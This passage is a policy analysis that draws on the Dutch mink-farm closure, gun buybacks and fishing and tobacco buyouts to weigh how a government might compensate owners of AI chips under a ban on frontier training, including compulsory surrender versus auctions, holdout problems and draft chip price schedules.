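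Nobody could know what pelts would sell for in 2021, 2022 and 2023. A difference of one euro in the assumed price changed the sector's total loss by €13.3 million. Van Lenthe and colleagues therefore advised the government to rely on past prices and to leave out the peak of 2010–2013. They calculated the yearly loss per female at several pelt prices, once with average costs from the previous five years and once with costs from 2020:

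| Pelt price | Loss with five-year average costs | Loss with 2020 costs |
|---|---|---|
| €21 | €12 | €34 |
| €24 | €28 | €51 |
| €25 | €34 | €56 |
| €27 | €45 | €67 |
| €29 | €56 | €78 |

The minister chose a pelt price of €24, close to the 2015–2019 average of €25.25, and the 2020 costs, which were the lowest in years. Pelts had sold for less than €20 in 2018–19 and for about €20 at an auction in September 2020, when the pandemic had halved worldwide sales.

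Mixing recent figures with averages raised the award. Using recent figures for both (€21 and the 2020 costs) gives a loss of €34 per female, as does using averages for both (about €25 and five-year costs). The combination in the policy rule gives €51, which is 50% more. For the farm with 1,500 females, this choice was worth €76,500 before the discount.

There was a case for using the 2020 costs. They had fallen mainly because the feed mills, knowing that Dutch mink farming was ending, had stopped saving for new machinery and lowered their prices. Feed would probably have stayed cheaper until 2023. But mink farmers owned the mills. One was a cooperative with more than 80 of them as members, and the other belonged to a single large farmer. Since cheaper feed increased the compensation, van Lenthe and colleagues checked whether the mills had lowered their prices for that purpose. Prices were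 already low on invoices from May 2020, three months before the announcement, and the valuers found nothing suspicious in the accounts. However, the price cut was larger than the mills' 2019 profits could explain, and the valuers had no time to investigate further.

Van Horne and colleagues reached a lower figure of €43.80 per female, or €197,100 over three years for the standard farm. They used the higher pelt price of €25.25, but assumed that a closed farm would also save about €20,000 a year in overheads such as bookkeeping, insurance and a car. The policy rule treated these costs as unavoidable and did not deduct them from the award. Some insurance and accounting bills continue after a farm closes, but they are unlikely to last three years.

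Another of their calculations supports the higher award. Depreciation and interest on sheds, cages and machinery cost between €27.52 and €40.75 per female each year. With overheads of about €13, a farm's fixed costs are €41 to €54, so €51 roughly covers them and leaves the owner little profit. This holds for farms with fairly new buildings, but owners who had long since recovered the cost of their sheds received the same €51.

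Dutch officials usually assess such claims individually. Van Lenthe and colleagues instead recommended a flat rate for lost income, because separate panels would each have had to guess future pelt prices and might have treated similar farms differently. The drawback is that a flat rate underpays the best farms and overpays the worst. Van Lenthe and colleagues wanted individual assessment for tax losses and falls in land value, but the minister did not provide for it. A flat rate would be harder to use for losses on AI models, because AI developers, unlike mink farms, do not all sell much the same product.

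The same rate applied to farms of every size. Van Horne and colleagues found almost no difference in loss per female between small and large farms, largely because they assumed the same revenue and feed costs per animal on every farm. Eight farms had more than 12,500 females each and together kept almost a third of the national herd. The average farm in this group would receive about €4.1 million for lost income after the discount. The Socialist Party, which had helped write the original ban, called the scheme a golden handshake that would make the larger farmers millionaires.

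### Farms the authorities had already culled

By November 2020 the authorities had killed about 423,000 adult females and nearly 2.4 million young mink on infected farms. The owners had already received compensation for the value of their animals under animal health law. These farms had no mink when the early ban began, so officials had to decide whether the ban had cost their owners anything.

The minister accepted that the ban had taken the same three years from these farmers as from everyone else, since without it they could have bought new animals after the outbreak and continued until 2024. But they would first have had to pay for breeding stock. If the state ignored that cost, it would in effect pay for the same females twice, once when it killed them and again as part of the compensation for lost income.

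The policy rule therefore deducts €38 per female from the three-year award of €153. If culled, the standard farm would receive €172,500 for lost income, the same €133,000 for the owner's time, and nothing for unsold females. After the 15 percent discount, the payment would be €259,675. That is about €55,000 less than an uninfected farm received, and close to what the state had already paid for the females.

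Van Horne and colleagues had proposed a larger deduction of €54.88. They assumed that a farm restarting production would need one male for every four females, at €70 each. The minister counted far fewer males, because the culling records showed hardly any. Farmers kill most males for their pelts after the mating season, and most of the culling took place later in the year.

The lower deduction suits the culled farms because it matches what the state had paid them. The minister also applied it to farms that had stood empty all year for commercial reasons. Those owners had received no culling payment and would have had to pay full price for new males as well as females to restart, so €54.88 would have been more accurate for them. Neither deduction allows for what the new females would have been worth when the farm finally closed in 2024. At about €20 a pelt, their value would have added €30,000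 for the standard farm, which suggests that the formula somewhat underpaid the culled farms.

### The bill

The government reserved up to €150 million, with €130 million for compensation and €20 million for running the scheme. The €32 million for demolition and conversion brought the package to about €180 million. The government also spent €4.6 million on training and coaching for farmers and their staff. Payments for culled animals were separate, and the Party for the Animals put the total cost to taxpayers at more than €200 million.

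Van Horne and colleagues had estimated the sector's loss at €90 million to €120 million. Members of parliament asked why the government had reserved more than this when it intended to pay only 85 percent of the loss. The minister replied that the estimate left out severance pay and the time owners needed to find other work. On the standard farm, the owner's time alone makes up more than a third of the total loss. By November 2021 the government reportedly expected to overspend by €12.6 million.

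Administration looks expensive for so few claimants. The €20 million reserved for it comes to more than €150,000 for each of the 128 farms that existed in 2019, although the compensation formula needs only a few figures. But the reserve was an upper limit, and it also had to cover computer systems, outside experts and appeals. It equaled about 15 percent of compensation, a slightly smaller share than Australia had spent on running its gun buyback.

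The food safety authority suggested paying only farmers who obeyed the ban. The minister rejected this because the Convention required compensation whether or not farmers had obeyed, though applicants had to sign a statement that they had stopped keeping mink. The minister also refused to stop farmers from selling their cages abroad or starting again in another country. A ban on selling the equipment would have further restricted farmers' use of their property without serving a Dutch public interest, and the Netherlands had no power over farms elsewhere. The scheme ended mink farming in the Netherlands, but the government had no figures on how many farmers intended to move.

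### Denmark and Poland

Denmark had a much larger mink industry than the Netherlands and no law that was about to close it. In November 2020 its government ordered the killing of every mink in the country and offered farmers a bonus for each animal if they culled quickly. The government turned out to have no legal authority to order the killing of healthy herds outside the infected areas, so the bonus was encouraging farmers to destroy their businesses before parliament had passed the necessary law. A bonus for speed suits an emergency in which each week of delay adds to the danger, but a mistaken cull cannot be reversed.

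In January 2021 Danish political parties agreed on compensation of up to 18.8 billion kroner (about €2.5 billion), nearly 20 times what the Netherlands had reserved for its farmers. The size of the Danish industry explains part of the gap. Most of the rest arose because, under the laws in force before the outbreak, Danish farmers could expect to continue indefinitely while Dutch farmers had three years left.

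Poland's 2025 fur law returns to a long transition, letting farms operate until the end of 2033, but it pays those that close sooner. The payment is reportedly 25 percent of a farm's average yearly revenue for closure by the start of 2027, and it falls by five percentage points a year after that.

At those rates, the scale would probably persuade only the weakest farms to close early. With pelts at €24, the standard Dutch farm keeps about 38 percent of its revenue after paying the costs it could avoid by closing. Even with pelts at €21 and the higher average costs, it keeps about 10 percent. A Polish farmer with similar margins would earn more from another year of farming than the five points lost by waiting. To persuade owners to give up AI chips early, a falling payment would likewise have to drop by more each year than the chips could earn that year.

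## Choosing between compulsory surrender and voluntary sale

A government that has banned frontier AI development must decide whether owners may refuse to give up their chips. The governments behind the four programmes chose differently:

| Programme | Who had to take part | How the price was set | Total and unit cost | Source of the money | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian guns, 1996–97 | Every owner of a banned gun | National list of March 1996 prices | A$304 million; about A$475 a gun | One-year rise in a health levy on income | An estimated 40 to 80 percent of banned guns |
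| Pacific groundfish boats, 2003 | Nobody | Reverse auction | $45.7 million; about $500,000 a boat | $10 million from taxpayers, the rest a loan to the industry | No obligation; 91 boats left, with over a third of trawl capacity |
| US tobacco quotas, 2004 | Every owner lost the quota but could decline the money | Flat rates in the Act | About $9.6 billion; $7 a pound to owners, $3 to growers | Levy on tobacco companies | All quotas ended |
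| Dutch mink farms, 2021 | Every farm | Formula for three lost years, less 15 percent | Up to €130 million; about €314,500 for a farm with 1,500 breeding females | National budget | All farms closed |

The costs exclude administration. Many other fishing buybacks achieved less than the Pacific one. The tobacco and mink programmes were complete and the Australian one was not, but generous payment does not explain the difference. The US government could cancel a quota in its own records, and Dutch inspectors could easily find a mink farm, but Australian police often had to wait for owners to come forward.

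### Three meanings of "voluntary"

A trawler owner who stayed out of the 2003 auction kept the boat, the permit and the right to fish. To buy a boat, the government therefore had to pay at least what it was worth to its owner. Owners who didn't sell could even gain, because they had fewer boats to compete with.

Tobacco quotas ended whether or not their owners accepted the money. Congress could have offered much less than $7 a pound and still ended every quota, so the price was a question of fairness and politics.

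Australian law required owners of unregistered guns to surrender them, but owners who stayed silent could probably keep them. Suppose a hidden gun is worth $1,000 to its owner, who sees a 5 percent chance that the police will find it. If they do, the owner would lose the gun and face a penalty that he would pay $10,000 to avoid. Keeping the gun is therefore worth $450 to him, which is its expected value of $950 minus an expected penalty of $500. An offer of $500 should persuade him if he thinks only about money. If the chance of discovery is 1 percent, keeping the gun is worth $890 and the same offer fails.

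Governments may not learn how many owners refused to surrender banned items. After a terrorist attack in March 2019, New Zealand banned many semi-automatic guns and bought them back. Owners handed in 61,332, but estimates of how many they should have surrendered ranged from 55,000 to 240,000, according to *A-G Report Says No Evidence To Back Up Safety Claims*, a press release from the gun owners' group COLFO that cites the country's Auditor-General. The compliance rate could therefore have been anywhere from about 26 percent to nearly 100 percent. The Auditor-General still found that police had managed the scheme effectively and paid appropriate compensation, according to 1News' *Gun buyback report finds effective managing by police* (2020).

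### Canada's compulsory ban with optional payment

Canada's federal gun programme combines a compulsory ban with compensation that owners may decline. In May 2020, after a gunman killed 22 people in Nova Scotia, the government banned about 1,500 models and variants of what it calls assault-style firearms. Later orders raised the total to more than 2,500, according to The Canadian Press' *Legal battle over federal firearms ban heads to Supreme Court of Canada* (2026).

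Individual owners in Canada who wanted payment for their banned guns had to declare them between 19 January and 31 March 2026. Those who did not declare them must hand them to police without payment, export them or have them deactivated at their own expense. Owners who keep a working banned gun after the amnesty ends could lose their gun licence and face prosecution, according to the Government of Canada's *Declaration period for the Assault-Style Firearms Compensation Program closing* (2026).

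CP24's *Federal gun buyback program will likely miss mark* (2026) reported that the government set aside C$248.6 million for these owners, enough for about 136,000 guns at an average of roughly C$1,830 each. The Government of Canada (2026) announced at the launch that officials planned to process declarations mainly in order of arrival while funds lasted. Owners declared only about 68,000 guns, half the number the government had expected, so the money did not run short.

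Even that figure overstates what the programme collected. In June the Government of Canada promised to pay for every declared gun that passed validation (*Firearms compensation program for businesses closes*, 2026). But according to the gun-control group PolySeSouvient (2026), provincial laws kept the programme out of Alberta and Saskatchewan, leaving about 8,600 declared guns uncollected. The programme therefore collected at most about 60,000 guns from individuals, or 44 percent of the government's estimate. It ended in October, and as of late November the government had not published a final count.

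CFJC Today's *Gun buyback tally of over 67,000 firearms falls well short* (2026) reports that several other provinces, including Ontario, also declined to help. Most police services were reluctant too, and the national association of police chiefs warned that collection could become a significant burden. A government can make surrender compulsory and still lack people willing to collect what owners surrender.

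Total funding since 2020 came to C$742 million, including police collection, computer systems and a call centre, according to an official email reproduced in *Critical Media Advisory, will they act?* by the CCFR, the gun owners' group leading the court challenge to the ban. Much less has reached owners. Public Safety Canada, the federal department in charge, had advanced C$90.3 million for payments to individuals by the end of June, according to its *Quarterly Financial Report for the quarter ended June 30, 2026*. A late September entry in government records listed C$58.4 million in payments to individuals, according to *Public Safety Canada lists $58.4 million in buyback payouts to gun owners*, an article in the partisan outlet Rebel News. That would pay for about 32,000 guns at the budgeted average, but the entry does not state what period it covers.

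The deadlines also gave owners a reason to wait. The amnesty was due to end on 30 October 2026. In March the Supreme Court agreed to hear the challenge to the 2020 ban, and in June the government extended the amnesty until 90 days after the ruling, which it expects in 2027. PolySeSouvient counts this as the fourth extension. The court heard the case on 9 and 10 November. Bulowski (2026) reported in *Supreme Court to have final say on federal firearms ban* that a lawyer for one of the groups opposing the ban expects the later bans to fall if the 2020 one does.

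Owners thus had to accept or refuse the money before they knew whether the ban would survive. Suppose an owner could get C$1,830 for a gun, saw a one-in-three chance that the court would strike down the ban, and intended to obey the law either way. Waiting made sense only if that owner valued the gun at more than three times the offer, or about C$5,500. Few owners probably valued their guns that highly, so the court case alone does not explain the low turnout. Some owners may expect weak enforcement or a later repeal. PolySeSouvient blames disinformation from the gun lobby, while a gun retailer told CP24 that older owners struggled with the online forms. The estimate of 136,000 guns may also have been too high.

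Businesses claimed compensation for about 74,000 guns, more than individual owners did. A shop cannot sell banned stock domestically, so the government's offer is usually the best it can get. Companies that own AI chips would likewise care mostly about the price, but many could still earn money from their chips under a ban on training.

The question in the Supreme Court case is whether the federal cabinet exceeded its powers by banning the guns through regulations. Two lower courts ruled that it had not. Legislators could avoid that dispute by writing an AI ban into a statute. They could also keep the payment window open until the main court challenges are over, or store surrendered chips until then so that owners could get them back. Storage would be only a partial remedy, because chips lose value quickly as better ones appear.

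### The case for an auction

If owners could lawfully keep their chips, a government could buy some of them through a reverse auction. Officials know little about an operator's electricity costs, customer contracts or plans for replacing hardware, but the operator can take these into account when it names a price. An owner with ageing chips and expensive power would probably ask for less than one with a new data centre and a long contract, so the government would find the cheapest sellers without having to value every site. Even a failed auction can help officials set a fixed price, as it did for Maryland's crab licences.

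An auction also needs less force. Police do not have to search for chips whose owners refuse to sell, and a seller who named the price has little reason to sue over it. Opponents of the ban would have fewer grievances to campaign on, although they might still object to the cost.

Voluntary sale works best if the aim is to reduce total computing capacity, for example so that fewer copies of existing models can run at once or fewer experiments can be done on new ones. Removing 10,000 H100-equivalents from one company would then help about as much as removing them from another. The agency could therefore rank bids by price per H100-equivalent, and a few refusals would do little harm. As in fishing buybacks, the agency would first have to limit new supply, or sellers could spend the money on better chips.

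### One remaining owner

An auction works much less well for a ban on training above a fixed limit. Suppose a country has four data-centre owners, each with 50,000 H100-equivalents, and the government wants to make sure that nobody can carry out a training run of 10²⁴ operations. Based on figures from Scher and colleagues, any one of the four could do so in less than six hours. Buying out three owners would remove 75 percent of the capacity, but the fourth could still complete the run in the same time.

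The price also rises as owners sell. Suppose each data centre is worth $1 billion to its owner while all four are operating. When one closes, its customers look for computing elsewhere and the other three can charge more. With invented but plausible values, the sales might go as follows:

| Sale | Lowest price the next owner accepts | Government's total spending | Capacity removed | Can anyone still exceed the limit? |
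|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion | 25 percent | Yes |
| Second | $1.2 billion | $2.2 billion | 50 percent | Yes |
| Third | $1.6 billion | $3.8 billion | 75 percent | Yes |
| Fourth | $2.5 billion | $6.3 billion | 100 percent | No |

A government that only wanted to cut capacity by a quarter could stop after spending $1 billion. Buying all four voluntarily would cost $6.3 billion, whereas compulsory surrender at the original value would cost $4 billion. A voluntary scheme with a $4 billion budget would spend nearly all of it without buying all four.

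Even $6.3 billion may be too low, because owners can foresee that the first seller will get $1 billion and the last $2.5 billion, so nobody wants to sell first. Competition does not lower the price, because an agency that needs all four data centres has nobody else to buy from. Each owner can ask for as much as the government is willing to pay to complete the set.

Fishing buybacks provide some evidence that owners who stay gain when others leave. Strabo and colleagues found that the remaining trawlers on the Pacific coast earned more where more of their competitors had left, which helped them repay the buyback loan. In an AI buyback, such gains would reward the owners whose refusal to sell did the most damage.

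How fast the price rises depends on customers' alternatives. If they can easily rent computing abroad, closing one domestic data centre barely raises prices, and the remaining owners gain little by waiting to sell. But then developers can probably move their training abroad too, so the purchases achieve less.

A government could make its offer conditional on all four owners accepting. No owner would then lose by signing early, but each would have a veto and could demand extra for not using it. A lower threshold would be better. If owners of, say, half the capacity accepted by a certain date, the law would require the rest to sell on the same terms. Similarly, in the Pacific groundfish buyback, a majority vote committed the whole industry to repaying the loan. The lower threshold would keep some of the consent that makes auctions attractive, although owners who refused would still face compulsory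 surrender.

The holdout problem is smaller if the law forbids training above the limit but lets owners keep their chips. The fourth owner could then lawfully sell computing only for other uses. It would still profit from scarcity, and it could resume training before the others if the ban were repealed. Whether that owner is dangerous in the meantime depends on how well inspectors can monitor how its chips are used.

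### Different rules for different owners

Owners differ in how easily they can hide their chips and how much harm a refusal would do, so a single rule for all of them would be simple but may suit some poorly.

The case for compulsion is strongest for companies with large data centres, since any one of them could defeat the ban. Officials can find these companies without much help, and there are few enough that each one's holdings can be valued individually. Their managers also answer to shareholders, so they would struggle to justify accepting less than they could get by waiting.

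A strict ban on sales would leave AI chip makers and dealers with stock that few buyers could lawfully purchase, much like tobacco quotas that Congress had already cancelled. Most firms would accept a reasonable offer, so compulsory surrender would mainly affect the few that hoped to sell illegally. Canada's gun buyback offers one way to price such stock. It pays businesses roughly what they would have paid for a gun in or before 2020, plus C$250 for packing, storage and related costs, according to the Government of Canada's *Compensation model for the Assault-Style Firearms Compensation Program*. Australia was more generous and paid its dealers the full retail price. An AI scheme could also let dealers export their stock, as Canada does, but only to countries with equally strict controls.

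Owners of small clusters, with a few dozen chips, resemble owners of unregistered guns. Surrender or registration could be compulsory above a threshold such as the 16 H100-equivalents in the MIRI draft, but much of the compliance would depend on payment, because officials might never find owners who stayed silent. The offer should therefore remain open until the compliance deadline. Canada's offer closed in March, seven months before the original deadline, so owners who changed their minds later had no financial reason to come forward. Below the threshold, sales could be voluntary, since a single refusal would matter little.

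**Foreign owners.** A government can apply the same rules to every data centre on its territory, whoever owns it, but foreign owners may have extra protection because many investment treaties require compensation when a state takes their property. The government cannot force foreign companies to surrender chips held abroad; it can only offer to buy them. If factories kept making more chips, these purchases would mostly raise demand for new ones.

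No government can order another to surrender its chips, so a buyback between countries would be closer to a voluntary fishing buyback, with political pressure added. The holdout problem is also worst between countries. In a post about countries that refuse to join an agreement, the MIRI Technical Governance Team warns that a single reckless project outside it could undo the restraint of every country inside it. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They think a pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years.

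The MIRI team's proposal would compensate states mostly in kind. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for permitted work, and richer members would help poorer ones with the cost of monitoring. Countries that stayed out would lose access to new chips and might face sanctions or bans on their AI services. Those that kept trying to build superintelligence could eventually face sabotage. A member that wanted to leave would have 12 months to help disable its large clusters.

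A state that holds out may also see its position weaken over time. Its chips will wear out and become obsolete, and the MIRI team expects it to struggle to replace them because a handful of companies in a few countries control the supply chain. In the four-owner example, by contrast, the last owner's position improves as the others leave. However, researchers outside the coalition could reduce the state's disadvantage by finding ways to train dangerous models with fewer chips. The team thinks a country with little hardware would need many years to cancel out the coalition's advantage this way, but that forecast is hard to test.

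### Leaving the chips with their owners

A government could also let owners keep their chips but restrict how they use them, and pay only for the lost use. The MIRI draft proposes such restrictions but no payment for lost use. The Dutch mink formula shows how officials might calculate one.

Suppose each of the four data centres is worth $1 billion without restrictions and $700 million if it cannot train large models. Compensating the owners for this restriction would cost $300 million each, or $1.2 billion in total, compared with $4 billion for compulsory purchase. The public would keep the useful services the chips provide. No owner could profit by selling last, because all four would stay in business under the same rules.

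Past accounts could understate an owner's loss. If training brought in 30 percent of an owner's revenue, the loss could exceed 30 percent, because under the ban all the chips that once trained models would compete for other work and lower the price of computing for everybody. Officials would have to estimate the new price, much as Dutch officials had to guess the price of pelts.

The greater danger is that the chips remain available, so a large data centre could resume training almost immediately if the agreement collapsed or an operator evaded the inspectors. Paying in yearly instalments would help, because the government could stop paying an owner who failed an inspection, but the threat of losing those payments would not deter an owner who expected to gain far more from a forbidden model.

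If an owner had to switch off a cluster because inspectors could not verify its use, full compensation would cost about as much as buying the chips. The government might as well buy them and decide whether to store, reuse or destroy them.

Canada offers a permanent version of this approach for guns. Owners may deactivate a gun and keep it, and businesses that do so receive a flat C$400, or C$700 for certain very powerful types. An equivalent for AI would be a modification that let a chip run existing models but permanently stopped it from training new ones. The modification would have to withstand attempts to undo it by an owner with skilled engineers and plenty of time.

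### Evidence that would favour each choice

Testing inspectors would give the most useful evidence on whether to leave chips in place. Before the ban took effect, a government could ask a skilled team to hide a training run inside a monitored data centre that was also serving ordinary customers. If inspectors caught the team every time, even when the team knew their methods, the government could restrict how the chips were used for much less than it would cost to buy them. If inspectors often missed the hidden run, the government would have a strong case for taking the chips or switching them off.

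An auction would look better if the danger depended on the total amount of computing and many medium-sized owners held most of the chips. Officials could test the market with a small first round. They would want to see many bids, a wide range of prices and little change in what the remaining owners charged for computing. A sharp rise in rental prices, or higher asking prices in the second round, would suggest that owners could profit by waiting to sell.

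Compulsory surrender becomes more attractive the fewer chips a dangerous training run needs. Scher and colleagues expect better algorithms and data to allow a training run of a given size to produce more capable models. An owner with too few chips to matter when the ban begins could therefore become a threat a few years later without buying more. A law that starts with voluntary sales for small owners would need a way to move them into the compulsory group. It would also need to set the reference date and valuation method in advance, so that these owners gain nothing by waiting.

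## Setting prices for AI chips

Officials need a rough estimate of the chips' value whether owners sell or surrender them. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 can support a value of less than $8,000 or almost $40,000 for the same two-year-old H100, depending on the method and the date.

### What the payment covers

Nvidia's H100 usually comes in a server with eight chips. Hashrate Index's *Introducing The AI Hardware Price Index* puts the median asking price of a new server at $324,438, or $40,555 a chip. One seller asks $179,000 for a bare board with the eight chips, or about $22,400 a chip. The other 45 percent of the server's price therefore covers mostly ordinary processors, memory, storage, casing and assembly. A government could take only the boards and let owners keep the rest, which cannot train a large model without them. Owners may find those parts hard to sell, though.

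This works less well for the newest equipment. *Доходность выше, чем у Bitcoin. ИИ-ускорители Nvidia B200 сейчас продаются дороже* (MPAK, 2026) reports that Nvidia has almost stopped making AI chips for separate sale and usually offers complete servers that cost millions of dollars. Officials would have to price each server as a whole.

Barkr, a firm that values chips for lenders, points out in *GPU Resale vs Rental* (2026) that a server in a data centre with secure power is worth more than the same server in a warehouse. (Most AI chips are GPUs, a type of processor.) But most of that extra value belongs to the site, which the owner keeps. If the government paid the server's installed value, it would be paying for a power connection it did not receive. The owner might find another tenant for the site, since new grid connections can take five to seven years in crowded areas. A ban would make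 that harder, because other data centres would be giving up power at the same time.

If the government lets owners keep their chips and pays only for the lost uses, it could pay part of the estimated loss at once and settle the rest after a year, when it knows what the chips rent for under the ban.

A ban might reduce the value of the newest chips the most. Tunguz, an investor, noticed that every major model release since September 2025 came before or during a jump in the rental price of Nvidia's B200, a chip from the Blackwell generation, which followed the H100. If the releases caused those jumps, a ban on new frontier models would lower B200 rental prices even for lawful work. The timing alone is weak evidence, since developers release models so often.

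### Choosing the reference date

A ban changes chip prices immediately. Forbidding a use drives away lawful buyers and should lower the price, whereas cutting off supply raises it. Servers with Nvidia's older A100 tripled in price to as much as $82,000 after a smuggling crackdown and a customs freeze in China, according to *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026). A government should therefore base compensation on prices from before its announcement, as Australia did in 1996.

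Unlike rifles, AI chips can change greatly in value within months. According to Tunguz, the hourly rent for a B200 rose from $2.31 in early March 2026 to $4.95 six weeks later. 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026) gives $6.75 for early September, and EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $9.52 for late November. The indexes may not be fully comparable, but moving the reference date by a few weeks could clearly change the compensation bill substantially.

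Averaging prices over the six or twelve months before the announcement would make the exact date less important and the price harder to manipulate. But in a rising market the average would be lower than the latest price, so recent buyers would lose money. The government could let anyone who bought during the averaging period claim what they paid, less a deduction for use.

Prices can also fall before the announcement if investors see a ban coming, as prices for Kentucky's tobacco quotas did. In that case, the averaging period should end before lawmakers introduce the bill. The American superintelligence bill of September 2026 does not seem to have lowered prices, since B200 rents kept rising that autumn.

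### Purchase price less depreciation

Companies already record a value for their chips. They spread the purchase price over the years they expect to use the equipment, known as its useful life, and subtract a share each year. For a chip that cost $30,000 two years ago, the result depends on the useful life:

| Useful life | Value after two years | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Four years | $15,000 | $1.5 billion |
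| Five years | $18,000 | $1.8 billion |
| Six years | $20,000 | $2.0 billion |

Large cloud companies once commonly wrote off servers over three or four years and now use five or six, according to *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026). In early 2025 Amazon cut this period back from six years to five for some of its equipment, citing the pace of AI development. At about the same time, Meta lengthened it to five and a half years for most of its servers.

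The investor Michael Burry argues that these lives are too long, and estimates that the companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, which makes their profits look higher. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied in November that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. Cooper also doubts Burry's conclusion. Under accounting rules, the life of equipment depends on how long a particular company expects to use it, so two companies can properly choose different lives for the same chip.

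Chips outlast even the longer estimates of their lifespan, so physical wear does not settle the question. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) found that cloud companies retired several older Nvidia chips after seven to nine years, and that one research centre replaced fewer than 1 percent of its A100s and H100s a year. But a working chip can earn too little to justify its electricity and space. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the performance each dollar buys in AI chips has risen about 49 percent a year since 2023.

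A buyback law should set one useful life for all owners' chips instead of relying on each company's own accounts. Under company accounts, one owner would get $18,000 and another $20,000 for identical chips, because the first had more cautiously assumed a shorter useful life. Companies that expected a ban could also lengthen the useful lives they assume for their chips in advance to get higher payments.

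Purchase cost is most useful for chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, because those chips have little or no resale market, but the two companies pay only production costs and their manufacturing partners' margin. By Epoch AI's figures for late 2025, an H100 cost about $26,000, while the same nominal capacity in Google's TPU v6e chips cost about $4,400. Paying Google its depreciated cost would cover what it spent, but Google would receive about a sixth as much as an Nvidia customer for the same nominal capacity.

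### Resale prices

Estimates of what a used H100 sells for differ widely. Harrison, writing for a company that resells old equipment, estimates $15,000 to $20,000 in *What a Retired H100 Is Actually Worth*. Barkr estimated $25,000 to $30,000 in April 2026. Stoa's marketplace home page, *The market behind AI hardware*, displays $25,860 but labels its sample quotes as illustrative. Hashrate Index reports a median asking price of $30,750 per chip for refurbished H100s in complete servers, though sellers often accept less than they ask.

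A price of about $26,000 for a working chip without its server seems reasonable. At that price, 100,000 chips would cost $2.6 billion, 30 percent more than under the six-year write-off. Resale values have fallen more slowly than accounting write-offs imply. MPAK, using data from the price-tracking firm Silicon Data, reports that the H100 has lost less than half its launch price in four years, while the A100 has fallen to about a quarter of its launch price.

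The B200 resells for 58 percent more than it cost at launch, according to the same data. A government that paid the resale price would give early buyers a large profit. Those buyers could argue that they would lose chips they could have sold for that much, but the high price depends on a boom that the ban is meant to end. If the government instead paid the average resale price over the previous year, it would compensate owners for part of the increase without treating the latest price as permanent.

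Resale prices are also unstable. Philpot's *Used GPUs for AI* reports that prices for used H100s reached $50,000 during the shortage of mid-2024 and then fell sharply. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* argues that the orderly resale of old chips can break down when new supply outpaces demand. The market may also be too small to show what a very large owner's chips are worth. SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026) reports that a marketplace opened in July 2026 had received requests for hundreds to tens of thousands of chips. An owner who tried to sell 100,000 at once would probably have to lower the price. But most owners had no plans to sell, so it would be harsh to value their chips at that lower price.

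A memory shortage has made equipment more expensive to replace. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that AI demand has sharply raised memory prices, and Peachey (2026), in *Your old GPU could be worth more than you think*, says the shortage could benefit people with old graphics cards. Neither isolates the shortage's effect on the price of an AI server. Replacement cost matters mainly to owners who may lawfully replace what they surrender, such as a university that still needs computers for climate models. A frontier developer could not lawfully buy a substitute for its training cluster.

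### Rental income

The government could instead estimate what a chip would have earned over its remaining life. Suppose an owner rents out an H100 for 80 percent of the hours in a year and spends $1 an hour, all year round, on electricity, space and staff. The chip has three years left, and the table discounts future income at 10 percent a year:

| Hourly rent | Where it comes from | Yearly income after costs | Value of three years | 100,000 chips |
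|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.70 | One-year contracts, October 2025 | $3,200 | $7,800 | $0.8 billion |
| $2.74 | Transactions, October 2026 | $10,400 | $26,000 | $2.6 billion |
| $3.53 | Advertised rates, October 2026 | $16,000 | $39,700 | $4.0 billion |

The lowest rent comes from SemiAnalysis and the other two from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). When the rent roughly doubles, the chip's value rises fivefold because the running costs stay the same. If transaction prices are the right measure, officials who used advertised rates would overpay by more than $13,000 a chip.

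The middle row happens to match the resale price, but only if rents stay level for three years. If they fell by 20 percent a year, the chip would be worth only about $17,600. Older chips tend to lose rental value. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* reports that advertised rents for the oldest group of chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06 an hour between October 2024 and November 2026, while rents for the group that includes the H100 rose from $1.35 to $1.60.

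Chip rents also cover software and customer support, so compensation based on rent would pay owners for more than their chips. According to IntuitionLabs, Amazon, Google and Microsoft charged between about $6.90 and $14.20 per chip-hour in September 2026, while specialist companies charged $2 to $6.80. Part of the gap reflects differences in chips and services.

Barkr considers resale prices a steadier guide than rents. It found that H100 rents had fallen 60 to 70 percent from their 2024 peak, while its resale index reached a record in March 2026. The contrast partly depends on the starting date. Between October 2025 and March 2026, contract rents in SemiAnalysis's data rose by almost 40 percent, so rents and resale prices were both rising, though resale prices moved less.

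A futures market, where traders agree today on a price for a later date, would give officials an independent forecast of chip rents. The exchange company CME planned to open one for H100 and B200 rents on 5 October 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*). In September, Campbell reported that regulators would not approve it in time (*Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*).

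Resale prices seem the best basis for compensating owners of standard Nvidia chips that the government takes away. They require fewer assumptions than rents and follow the market more closely than company accounts. Rents work better for owners who keep their chips and lose only some uses.

### A draft price schedule

A price schedule based on late 2026 prices might look like this, with each chip's age fixed on the reference date:

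| Chip | Under one year old | One to three years | Over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | – | – | $9,500 |
| H100 | $29,000 | $26,000 | $21,000 |
| H200 | $37,000 | $34,000 | – |
| B200 | $48,000 | $44,000 | – |
| B300 | $55,000 | $50,000 | – |

A dash means that few or no chips of that type are that age. The prices are for a working chip on its board. An owner who handed over the complete server would get another $5,000 a chip, roughly the difference between Hashrate Index's per-chip price for refurbished H100 servers and the $26,000 for the chip alone.

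The schedule uses Stoa's displayed prices for the A100, H200 and B200. The B300 has no comparable resale price, so the schedule adds 14 percent to the B200's price, which is how much more the B300 rented for in November. Chips under a year old get about 10 percent more than the middle price, and those over three years old get about 20 percent less. These adjustments are guesses, and officials would need records of actual sales to improve them.

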